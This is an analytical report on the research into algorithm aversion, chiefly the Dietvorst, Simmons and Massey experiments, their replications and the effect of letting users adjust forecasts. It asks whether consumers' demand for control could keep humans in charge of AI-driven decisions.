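# Algorithm aversion and the demand for adjustable algorithms: can customers' wish for control keep humans in charge of AI?

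## Algorithm aversion, the wish for control, and when a preference moves a market

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative, especially after they have seen it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018), they found that far more people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, and that letting them make tiny changes works about as well as allowing larger ones.

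Many people who turn down a forecast that beats their own will accept it if they can move it by a point or two. This is odd, because they presumably think little of the forecast, and so small a change hardly alters it. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result and did not much mind how much. Sellers of algorithmic products therefore have a commercial reason to leave their users some control. It is an open question whether that reason will last once people are used to the systems and the systems have improved.

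The answer affects who will make decisions in an economy that runs largely on AI. In *Position*, a paper on the gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) count consumer choice and voting among the means of human control that AI can weaken as it replaces human labour and thinking. If customers keep wanting a say and buy accordingly, firms will leave many decisions with people because doing so is profitable. Otherwise, keeping people in charge of those decisions will depend on law and on the rules that employers and professions set for themselves.

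### What the terms cover

An algorithm is any fixed or learned procedure that turns data into a forecast, a recommendation or an action, from a two-term formula to a large AI model. This definition also includes everyday rules that few people would call algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a commuter who takes public transport unless a taxi would save more than twenty minutes.

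Writers apply the term "aversion" to three situations. In the strict sense, people prefer the human even though the algorithm does better, which looks like a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe also describe looser uses, where the human does better or nobody knows which of the two does. In those cases, preferring the human may be sensible. From here on, this report uses the term in its strict sense. A seller loses the sale in all three situations, but a buyer who avoids a bad algorithm has a reason to change their mind when it improves, while a buyer who already avoids a good one may not.

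Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) coined the phrase *algorithm appreciation* for the opposite tendency, in which people give advice more weight because they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The same person can show both tendencies because researchers measure them against different things. For example, someone may trust a model more than a stranger but less than their own judgment.

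Logg and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the 2015 result, which concerns how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. In that study, participants who had seen neither the algorithm nor the human make forecasts chose the algorithm more often, though later papers often cite the study as proof that people generally distrust algorithms.

A wish for control can explain only some of these choices. As Sunstein and Gaffe note, control matters when people choose between deciding for themselves and relying on an algorithm. It cannot explain why a patient would follow a doctor's recommendation rather than a computer's, because the patient defers either way.

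An adjustable algorithm is one whose output the user may change, within limits or freely, before it takes effect. Overriding an algorithm means replacing its output with one's own decision. "Human in the loop" is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person can review, change or stop an automated decision before it takes effect. The term can mislead because it covers even a forecaster who may shift a model's output by only two points and so has very little left to decide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes set-ups that range from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end of the process, to real involvement along the way.

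### The older record: experts against formulas

Evidence that simple algorithms can match or beat experts predates modern AI by decades. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess, who counted, for each of 3,000 offenders, how many of 21 factors were in the offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

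In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the existing comparisons of human judgment with statistical methods, about 20 in all, on subjects from academic performance to parole violation. The statistical method equalled or beat human judgment in all of them. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie.) In 2000, Grove and others pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis and found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average.

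The studies behind that average were unevenly split. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) had already counted 64 studies that clearly favoured the algorithm, 64 that came out roughly level and 8 that favoured the human. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula did. Their training and experience made almost no difference to the results.

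According to Grove and Meehl, Meehl's book caused "considerable anxiety" among clinicians, but most professionals carried on as before. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

One common reply to Meehl was that sensible practitioners use both judgment and formulas. Grove and Meehl rejected this, arguing that someone with a file of facts about a patient or a prisoner must combine them into one prediction either by judgment or by formula. Adjustable algorithms are a similar compromise, which Dietvorst and colleagues defend on different grounds. They concede that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse, but argue that a slightly less accurate algorithm that people use will do more good than an unaltered one that they refuse. They also grant that a user who has important information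 that the algorithm lacks may improve the forecast, and that a tight limit on changes then reduces accuracy.

### Two routes from a preference to a market

A wish for control affects a market only if it changes what sellers offer or what buyers will pay. It could do either, and the consequences would differ.

A seller can add control to win over people who would otherwise refuse the product, which can be called the adoption route. The price need not rise, because the seller earns its return from the extra users. To get employees and customers to use algorithms more, Dietvorst and colleagues advised managers not to present the algorithm as all or nothing. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that users mostly make the model worse, so one would like to give them as little control as possible and still have them agree to use it. A seller on this route would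 lose nothing if customers never used the controls.

On the premium route, users accept a higher price, more effort or a worse result to keep the decision. The control premium is the money or expected earnings they give up. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, estimated that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to control their own payoff. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them.

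These figures do not apply directly to software, because the participants of Owens and colleagues chose between betting on themselves and betting on another person, with no algorithm involved. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, offers a closer comparison. It reports that 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19% one that acted for them, although the acting version produced the highest gains. Preferring the adviser meant giving up gains for control, but that is still different from a customer paying a higher bill.

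The routes also differ in how long they can last. A seller that added control to overcome customers' hesitation can hide the setting in a menu or drop it once they stop hesitating. But customers who value the act of deciding could keep paying a premium for control even if they trusted the system completely. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people might value deciding because they think choice is worthwhile in itself, want to be responsible for the outcome whether it is good or bad, or want to learn by choosing even if they make mistakes. They also suspect that some people dislike choosing and would be relieved to let an algorithm manage their investments or choose their route home. A market with both kinds of customer might end up with both adjustable and fully automatic products.

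### Five questions to put to each case

1. *Does the wish show in real choices and not only in surveys?* Economists separate stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what they choose when the choice has consequences. The gap can be wide. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results on consumer reactions to AI, from about 76,000 participants. Average resistance was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it shrank as the studies came closer to real conditions. A questionnaire in which most people insist on control is therefore weak evidence about sales.

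2. *Is it strong enough to cover what control costs in price, time and accuracy?* Somebody has to build the controls and support them. The user has to spend time reading and deciding, and where the user's judgment is worse than the algorithm's, the result suffers too. A rival that leaves the human out avoids all of this, and for that reason many expect competition to displace human decisions. A wish for control can be quite genuine and still be too weak to pay for itself.

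3. *Does it last as users gain experience and systems improve?* Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had come close to zero in the most recent years. MIT Sloan, summarising a separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, reports that people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment. Better systems should meet the capability condition more often. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton about schools that were free to change a model's admissions recommendations as much as they liked; they started out sceptical and ended up using its output practically unaltered. None of this quite settles the matter, because aversion and the wish for control can come apart. A person may think a system excellent and still want the last word.

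4. *Does satisfying it require control that changes outcomes?* Simmons, in the same interview, predicted that people would accept a self-driving car more readily if it had some awkward, rarely needed way of taking over, even if they learned that nobody ever had to use it. At the far end lies placebo control, a setting that users can operate but that does not change what the system does. If a token control sells as well as a real one, demand will keep a button in the product without keeping a person in charge of anything.

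5. *Does the person who wants control choose the product?* Dietvorst and colleagues address their advice to managers dealing with employees and with customers, but these groups have different kinds of power. A customer can buy elsewhere. An employee whose firm has bought the software can complain, work around it or resign, and a defendant whose bail depends on a risk score has no purchase to withhold. Buyers are not the only ones who decide, either. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that law already regularly affects whether humans stay in the loop or leave it, so a person's presence there may reflect a legal duty and reveal nothing about demand.

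## Forecasters who saw the algorithm err: the 2015 experiments

The evidence that visible mistakes drive people away from algorithms comes mainly from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Participants had to bet on either a statistical model or a person, with a few dollars at stake. They could not adjust the model's forecasts, only use them unchanged or not at all.

### Two forecasting tasks and one bet

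In three of the studies, participants acted as an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and estimated each student's percentile for success among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and later promotions and raises. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011, using five facts about each state, including its population rank and its number of major airports. For each task, Dietvorst and colleagues built a model that used the same facts as the participants and no others.

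The sessions began with practice rounds, 15 in the studies about students and 10 in those about states. In all but one study, participants were randomly assigned to watch the model's forecasts, make their own, or do both, which let them compare the two. They saw the true answer after each round. A control group skipped the practice.

Then everyone chose whose forecasts would set their bonus. In the first student study, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and one choice covered all ten. In the state studies, the bonus depended on a single forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

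The first student study had 361 participants, and the two state studies had 410 and 1,036. In another student study, all 206 participants saw forecasts from both the model and the human, and Dietvorst and colleagues tested different rules for paying participants. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study.

The model did better than people in every study, but its lead depended on the task. People made 15 to 29% more error than the model when forecasting students' success and 90 to 97% more when ranking states. Students' success is hard to predict. In the first study, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, and betting on oneself $1.38. By the standard used for payment, the model was wrong about four times in five,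 so people who watched it for 15 rounds could see many errors.

### What people chose

*Reproducing the original findings* reanalyzes the data from the larger state study and gives exact counts of the choices. The table shows the shares from that reanalysis beside the average confidence that participants reported to Dietvorst and colleagues, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What participants had seen | Participants | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
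|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Among people who had not seen the model perform, 57% bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. This supports Logg and colleagues' point that the study does not show a general distrust of algorithms. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not reliably change people's choices.

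The choices of people who saw both forecasters are harder to explain. Of the 741 across the five studies, 610 had watched the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues excluded the minority who had seen the human do better, the effect of seeing the model remained in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but was no longer statistically significant in the smaller state study.

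Participants who chose their own forecasts over the algorithm's gave up about 22% of their expected earnings in the first student study and about 40% in the larger state study. Both figures exceed the control premium of 8% to 15% that Owens and colleagues estimated, but the comparison is rough, because many of these participants probably did not think they were giving anything up.

### Why errors count against the model

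Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that varied what people saw. Seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one of them, where the human was a stranger. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly fell. Dietvorst and colleagues tested statistically whether these changes in confidence explained the bets. Lower confidence in the model explained part of the effect, and confidence in the human explained none of it.

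People's confidence in the model fell moderately after they saw it err. In most of the studies, they were then about as confident in the model as in the human, or slightly more so. But most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. The human forecaster was in effect the default, and the model generally had to seem clearly better for people to bet on it. A company selling an algorithm can likewise lose customers who think it is as good as their own judgment.

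Participants' expectations help to explain why the model's errors surprised them. In the larger state study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, but the true figure was about 2. After watching the model, people lowered their estimate for it to 15 or 16. After making forecasts, they also lowered their estimate for themselves, to between 8 and 9. So they noticed their own misses, but their confidence in their own forecasts barely changed.

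One reason may be that people expect a person to improve. Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that people who think of an algorithm as a simple fixed rule will see an error as proof that the rule is bad, whereas a person who errs could still do better next time. In support of this, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that evidence of an algorithm learning makes them less averse to it.

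In the study with the stranger, participants gave up the decision whether they bet on the stranger or the model, so a wish to keep control cannot explain why seeing the model err still turned them away from it. However, participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this compares separate experiments, but they suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace.

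That extra reluctance could come from a wish for control or from overconfidence, and the study that varied the payment rule points towards overconfidence. Some of its participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other groups were, no more or less confident in the model's, and less likely to bet on the model.

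### How far the finding holds

Dietvorst and colleagues disclose in a footnote that similar studies before the first state study had given weaker results. They ran the first state study with a larger sample, 1,036 people, to make sure the effect was not due to chance, and it held. The disclosure is to their credit, but the weaker results suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the set-up.

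*Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes on repeating the experiment, lists one published replication, by Jung and Seiter in 2021. They used the state-ranking task and again found the effect. Without feedback, 67% of participants chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both forecasters. The original figures were 54% and 42%. When participants had only 12 seconds for each forecast, they lost confidence in themselves and 56% chose the algorithm. Letting people pick which four of the five facts the algorithm would use made no difference to how many chose it, so not every form of control reduces aversion.

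Other researchers doubt that people treat the algorithm unfairly. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a study from MIT, participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been and then chose between an AI and a human. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's larger. People abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the one they would expect from a human forecaster, but not when the feedback showed equal errors or merely because the AI had performed worse than they expected. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people update their view of the two forecasters' relative competence quite rationally.

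This could explain the behavior of the 2015 participants who saw only the model. They watched it miss by 23 percentiles, had no human record to compare it with, and may have assumed a person could do better. It is a weaker explanation for the 610 who saw the model outperform a person. That comparison should rationally have made the model more attractive to them than to people who had seen nothing. Perhaps they found it hard to keep a running score over 10 or 15 rounds, whereas the MIT participants were told the size of the error.

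*Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2024) gives some support to that reading. It used time series tasks, in which people forecast the next value from a run of past ones. Earlier studies of such tasks had found that feedback made people favour the algorithm, the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. But those studies measured how far people moved towards advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between two forecasters. When Harvey and De Baets also asked for a choice, the discrepancy disappeared. In a second experiment, they found that showing participants how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback. If a summary of the two records can do that, part of the aversion comes from people misjudging which forecaster is more accurate.

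The way the choice is set up may also inflate the measured aversion. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, point out that in the usual design people make their own forecast and must then discard it to use the algorithm's. They may be reluctant because they are attached to their own work, and might be just as unwilling to give it up for another person's forecast. Kotzian and colleagues instead gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either an algorithm or a second human, and asked them to produce a forecast from these. The study found very limited aversion.

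Attachment to one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the 2015 results, since the people who chose between the model and a stranger had no forecast of their own to defend. Kotzian and colleagues did find one difference in how people treated humans and algorithms. Participants were more likely to notice superior performance when it came from a human, and an algorithm needed a much larger lead before they saw it as better. That would help to explain why people could see the model outperform a human and still not be impressed by it.

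### The rival explanation: a gamble on near-perfection

Five years after co-writing the original paper, Dietvorst proposed a different explanation for why people reject the better forecaster. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is 2 units off feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are 10 and 12 units off. People who feel this way will prefer a forecaster with some chance of being almost exactly right, even if it is worse on average.

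For example, suppose an error causes displeasure equal to the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always 4 units off then causes a displeasure of 2 every time. A person who is exactly right half the time and 9 units off the other half has a larger average error, 4.5 units, but causes an average displeasure of only 1.5, so someone who wants to minimize displeasure will pick the person.

Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. The business school Chicago Booth describes several. In one, people chose between models with the same average performance and expected earnings, and would pay more to upgrade to the one more likely to be perfect. In others, participants preferred the model with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. These choices involved no human forecaster, so loyalty to people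 cannot fully explain the preference for variable performance.

Further studies varied how predictable the outcome was. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the task became more uncertain, as any forecaster's would. Participants then became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

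The 2015 data fit this account only in part. Dietvorst and colleagues considered a version of it and rejected it. In every condition of the larger state study, participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, even in the conditions where most of them bet on the human. Among participants who thought the model more likely to be perfect than they were, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. That 8-point gap should not exist if people chose only by the odds of perfection. But the gap in the full sample was larger, at about 14 points, and seeing the model perform did make people think it less likely to make a perfect prediction. So hopes of perfection may explain some of the original effect, while intolerance of the model's errors explains the rest.

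The payment rules did not create the aversion. Most of the 2015 bets paid only for forecasts that were exact or close, which gave people a reason to care about near-perfect answers. But aversion also appeared when Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for keeping their average error low.

Dietvorst has since put more weight on people's goals. In *People's Performance Goals Shape Their Use of Predictive Algorithms* (2024), he proposes that people decide whether to use an algorithm mainly by how well they expect it to perform. He told Chicago Booth that people treat their own judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm will meet a particular target, when they should ask whether it will outperform them. In one study, participants who believed the algorithm would outperform them stuck with human forecasts once they learned that it usually fell short of their goal.

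### What fewer visible errors would do to demand

If people avoid algorithms only because they see them err, demand for a human alternative should shrink as those errors become rarer. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose predictions were nearly perfect, or whose errors they never saw. They gave the example of patients, who often don't see the algorithm a doctor consults. They also cited the acclaim for the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model correctly predicted the winner of all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, but they doubted that people would be as enthusiastic about models with a less perfect record. On this explanation, a seller gains as much from hiding an error as from preventing it. Demand for a human would usually be low but could return after a conspicuous failure.

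The MIT account supports a firmer prediction, that if customers compare competence sensibly, an algorithm can win them over without being nearly perfect. It only has to err less than they think a person would, and they have to know it. Sellers with the better record would have a strong reason to publish the comparison, and demand for human forecasts would survive only where humans still seemed at least as good. The inattention that Kotzian and colleagues found would slow this down, because customers might overlook a modest lead, but they would notice a large enough one.

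Attachment to one's own work would also fade, because a customer who starts with the algorithm's answer has no forecast of their own to give up. Habit could weaken algorithm aversion too. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) suggests that people judge an algorithm's errors less harshly when they regard algorithms as the usual way of doing the task.

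Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is the strongest reason to think demand for human judgment could last, at least in some fields. Where outcomes are predictable, algorithms will get close enough to perfect that people should stop being reluctant to use them. In investing and parts of medicine, even the best possible algorithm will often be visibly wrong, because nobody can know the outcome in advance. Dietvorst and Bharti write that winning people over in such fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves", in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. But people's beliefs about an algorithm matter as well as its accuracy. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people may give a machine-learning system better odds of a near-perfect answer than a fixed formula with an identical record, because they expect the system to improve. Participants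 would also pay for variability in a model, so a seller could attract these customers with an algorithm that is exactly right more often and badly wrong more often, without putting a person back in charge of the forecast.

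## Forecasters who could adjust the algorithm: the 2018 experiments and their replications

In the 2015 bets, anyone who chose the model had to use its forecasts unchanged. In the experiments that appeared in print in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust the forecasts. They reasoned that people may reject an algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong and can do nothing about it. Being able to adjust the forecasts might make the errors easier to accept. The idea came partly from consulting work. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers had taken hiring models to companies, sure that they were offering the best advice available, but the companies were reluctant to give up their intuition.

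In all three main studies, participants predicted real American high school seniors' percentile scores on a standardized maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, including the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. The model used only these nine facts. There were no practice rounds this time. Dietvorst and colleagues told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so any reluctance to use it was a response to that figure and not to seeing the model miss repeatedly.

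### Ten percentiles or two

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory made forecasts for 20 students. They earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error. Three groups had to choose once, before the first forecast, between the model and their own judgment. In the first group, people who chose the model had to use its forecasts unchanged. In the second, they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in the third, they could overrule the model completely for 10 of the 20 students.

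Study 2 offered the same choice to 816 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with a top bonus of 50 cents. Dietvorst and colleagues varied the limit on adjustments to see how little control would be enough.

| Study | What people who chose the model could change | Chose the model | Average change they made, in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32% | none |
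| 1 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 5.3 |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% | none |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Cutting the permitted change by 80% made no detectable difference to how many people accepted the model. Dietvorst and colleagues were surprised that people with a limit of 5 or 2 didn't go close to the maximum every time, since those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5 on average.

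These results fit badly with the reasoning that prompted the experiments. A change of 2 percentiles cannot fix a forecast that is off by 17.5, let alone one that is off by 40. The bonus in Study 2 fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of error, so a 2-percentile change would have added only about 4 cents, even if every adjustment went in the right direction. Yet the option to adjust raised the share who chose the model by 21 points.

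The design may have exaggerated the effect somewhat. In the fixed group, the option to take the model began with the words "Use only", while the other groups read that they could adjust or overrule its forecasts "if need be". This difference in wording, rather than the control itself, could explain part of the result. People who chose the fixed model also had to enter their own forecasts for all 20 students, even though those forecasts did not count. Anyone who expected this had a reason to prefer the option in which their forecasts did count.

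Dietvorst and colleagues also point out that they tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles. A limit of 1 might have put people off, and a limit of 20 might have attracted more. They could not rule out that people were slightly sensitive to the size of the limit within the range they tested.

In both studies, the groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not. They did better because more of their members used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

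Study 1 had a fourth group that did not have to choose. Its members saw the model's forecast for each student and then entered any number they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for the fixed group, who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. Nobody in the fourth group differed from the model by more than 28 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the number they saw first. If so, a seller may not need to limit adjustments, because software that shows its answer first will keep most users fairly close to it even when they are free to change it.

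### After a round of experience

In the first two studies, people chose a forecasting method before they had used any. Study 3 tested what people would choose after using one. Its 818 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, made two sets of ten forecasts and could earn up to 50 cents for each set. The study randomly assigned their method for the first set. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

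Before they learned how they had done, everyone rated the method they had used. People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied than those who could not, and limiting the adjustments did not reduce their satisfaction. But they were only slightly more confident that the method had performed well, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Participants were right not to believe that adjusting the model would make the forecasts more accurate. In the first set, errors were smallest when people used the model unchanged and largest when they could adjust it freely. But those who adjusted freely earned only slightly less, an average of 18 cents compared with 19 cents for those who used the model unchanged.

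Participants then learned their average error and their earnings, and chose a method for the second set. They could use the model alone, their own judgment alone, or an adjustable version of the model, which for some had a limit of 10 percentiles and for others had none. More than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some form. The average errors in the second set were:

- 17.90 percentiles for people who adjusted the model within the limit
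- 18.20 for people who used the model alone
- 20.25 for people who adjusted it freely
- 24.50 for people who relied on their own judgment

These participants chose their own methods, so the figures partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance and does not show that users improved the model. The evidence for limiting adjustments is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or free adjustment. Those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors and earned more.

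People who had used an adjustable model were more willing to give up the ability to adjust it. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first set, 30% then chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been held to the fixed model. Nearly three-quarters of the fixed-model group chose an adjustable version. For a seller, this suggests that offering an override could win over hesitant customers, some of whom may soon be willing to do without it.

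One possible reason is that, compared with the others, people who had adjusted the model had more confidence in its forecasts relative to their own and guessed that its errors were smaller relative to their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people's satisfaction with the procedure may have improved their opinion of the model.

They also give another explanation in a footnote. People in the fixed group saw the model's forecasts but made none themselves, so they got no feedback on their own performance, which may have contributed to their preference for their own judgment. Somebody who has never tried to guess a stranger's maths score can easily imagine being good at it. Separating the effect of control from that of trying the task would have required another group that made forecasts without the model's help. If trying the task is what matters, letting customers attempt it unaided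 would prepare them for full automation just as well as giving them an override.

Even with the more generous reading, slightly more than half of those who had adjusted the model chose to keep adjusting it, at about the same rate with or without a limit (53% and 51%). The feedback in Study 3 was also gentler than in the 2015 experiments. Participants saw one average error after ten forecasts, while those in 2015 saw the correct answer after every forecast. Harvey and De Baets found that summaries of accuracy can remove the effect of feedback, so Study 3 may understate how people react to an adjustable algorithm when they see each of its errors.

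### The same wish when the adviser is a person

In a supplementary experiment, Study S5, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether the effect of letting people adjust forecasts was specific to algorithms. They offered 2,014 people forecasts from either the model or a past participant with no expertise, and told them in both cases that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only half could adjust the forecasts, by up to 5 percentiles. Being able to adjust them raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable.

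So people dislike committing themselves to any outside judgment they expect to be wrong sometimes, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Their wish for control should therefore survive even if they stop thinking of algorithms as strange or cold. But it gives human workers no advantage. Customers who want to adjust a forecast want to do it themselves, and a firm does not satisfy them by employing somebody to check the software. Given the same right to adjust, far more of these participants accepted the model's forecasts than a person's.

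### Other tasks and other kinds of control

Other researchers have since replicated the main finding on different tasks. The cleanest replication is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* by Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), who registered their plan before collecting the data. Their 280 participants, recruited through the research panel Prolific, used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The average was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model. This increase of 23 percentage points is almost the same as in Study 2.

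Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could take the place of control. They showed half of the participants charts of how the model weighed each factor, such as how demand rises and falls over the day. Among participants who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference is not significant, but explanations may still be useful. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one in their data. Participants also saw the charts before they knew that they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them. Still, the explanation had at most a small effect in a sample where a simple adjustment had a large one.

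Some people can improve on an algorithm's forecasts when they can see them. In the bicycle task, 68 of the 280 participants made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of those 68 had been able to see its predictions. But participants who could adjust the forecasts freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, which is worse than the model alone. A firm that lets everyone adjust forecasts freely will lose more accuracy from the other users than it gains from those who improve them.

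All of these experiments gave people control over the algorithm's output. A seller might prefer to let customers influence how the algorithm works, since this can be done without anyone overwriting a good forecast. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches with 157 students at a German university, who forecast a share price over ten rounds. The price depended on four factors and some random noise. Of the students who had no influence, 44% chose the algorithm. Of those who could move each forecast by up to €5, about 5% of the average price, 69% did. A third group could decide once, at the start, how heavily the algorithm should weigh one of the four factors, the mood of the market. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, not significantly more than in the group with no influence.

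Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result, and that influence over how the algorithm works is not enough. Their data are insufficient to support this conclusion. Each group had only 52 or 53 members, so an 11-point difference between the two kinds of control could easily be due to chance. The instructions also described market mood as the weakest of the four factors, so the students may have felt they were getting control over something unimportant.

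In the experiment, students who adjusted the algorithm's forecasts made them only slightly less accurate. They changed the forecasts by €2.11 on average, less than half of what they were allowed. Their forecasts were off by €13.52, compared with €13.40 for students who used the algorithm unaltered and €18.28 for those who relied on their own judgment. Switching from one's own judgment to the algorithm therefore improved accuracy about forty times as much as adjusting the algorithm reduced it.

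Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) made the same comparison in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. They use "outcome control" to mean a say in how the predictions enter the decision, and "process control" to mean a say in how the model is built. They found that people became more willing to use a model if they could choose the type of algorithm that would be trained, but not if they could choose its inputs. The finding about inputs agrees with the German result, and with Jung and Seiter's finding that letting people pick the facts an algorithm used made no difference. Inputs may be too far removed from the answer for people to feel that they influenced it, although that would not explain why choosing the type of algorithm works.

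Research on business forecasting offers some support for letting users choose the method. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of the software firms use to predict demand, reports that users who can choose the model and its settings tend to be more satisfied and to make fewer changes to its forecasts later. According to the review, they do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. For a seller worried about accuracy, this kind of control may reduce accuracy less than an override would, since the user chooses once and then mostly leaves the forecasts alone.

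When Cheng and Chouldechova gave people both kinds of control, aversion fell no further than with one kind alone. This extends the Study 2 result on the size of adjustments. People seem to want a say, but more control adds little once they have one. A seller can therefore offer whichever form of control is cheapest to provide, as long as customers recognise it as control.

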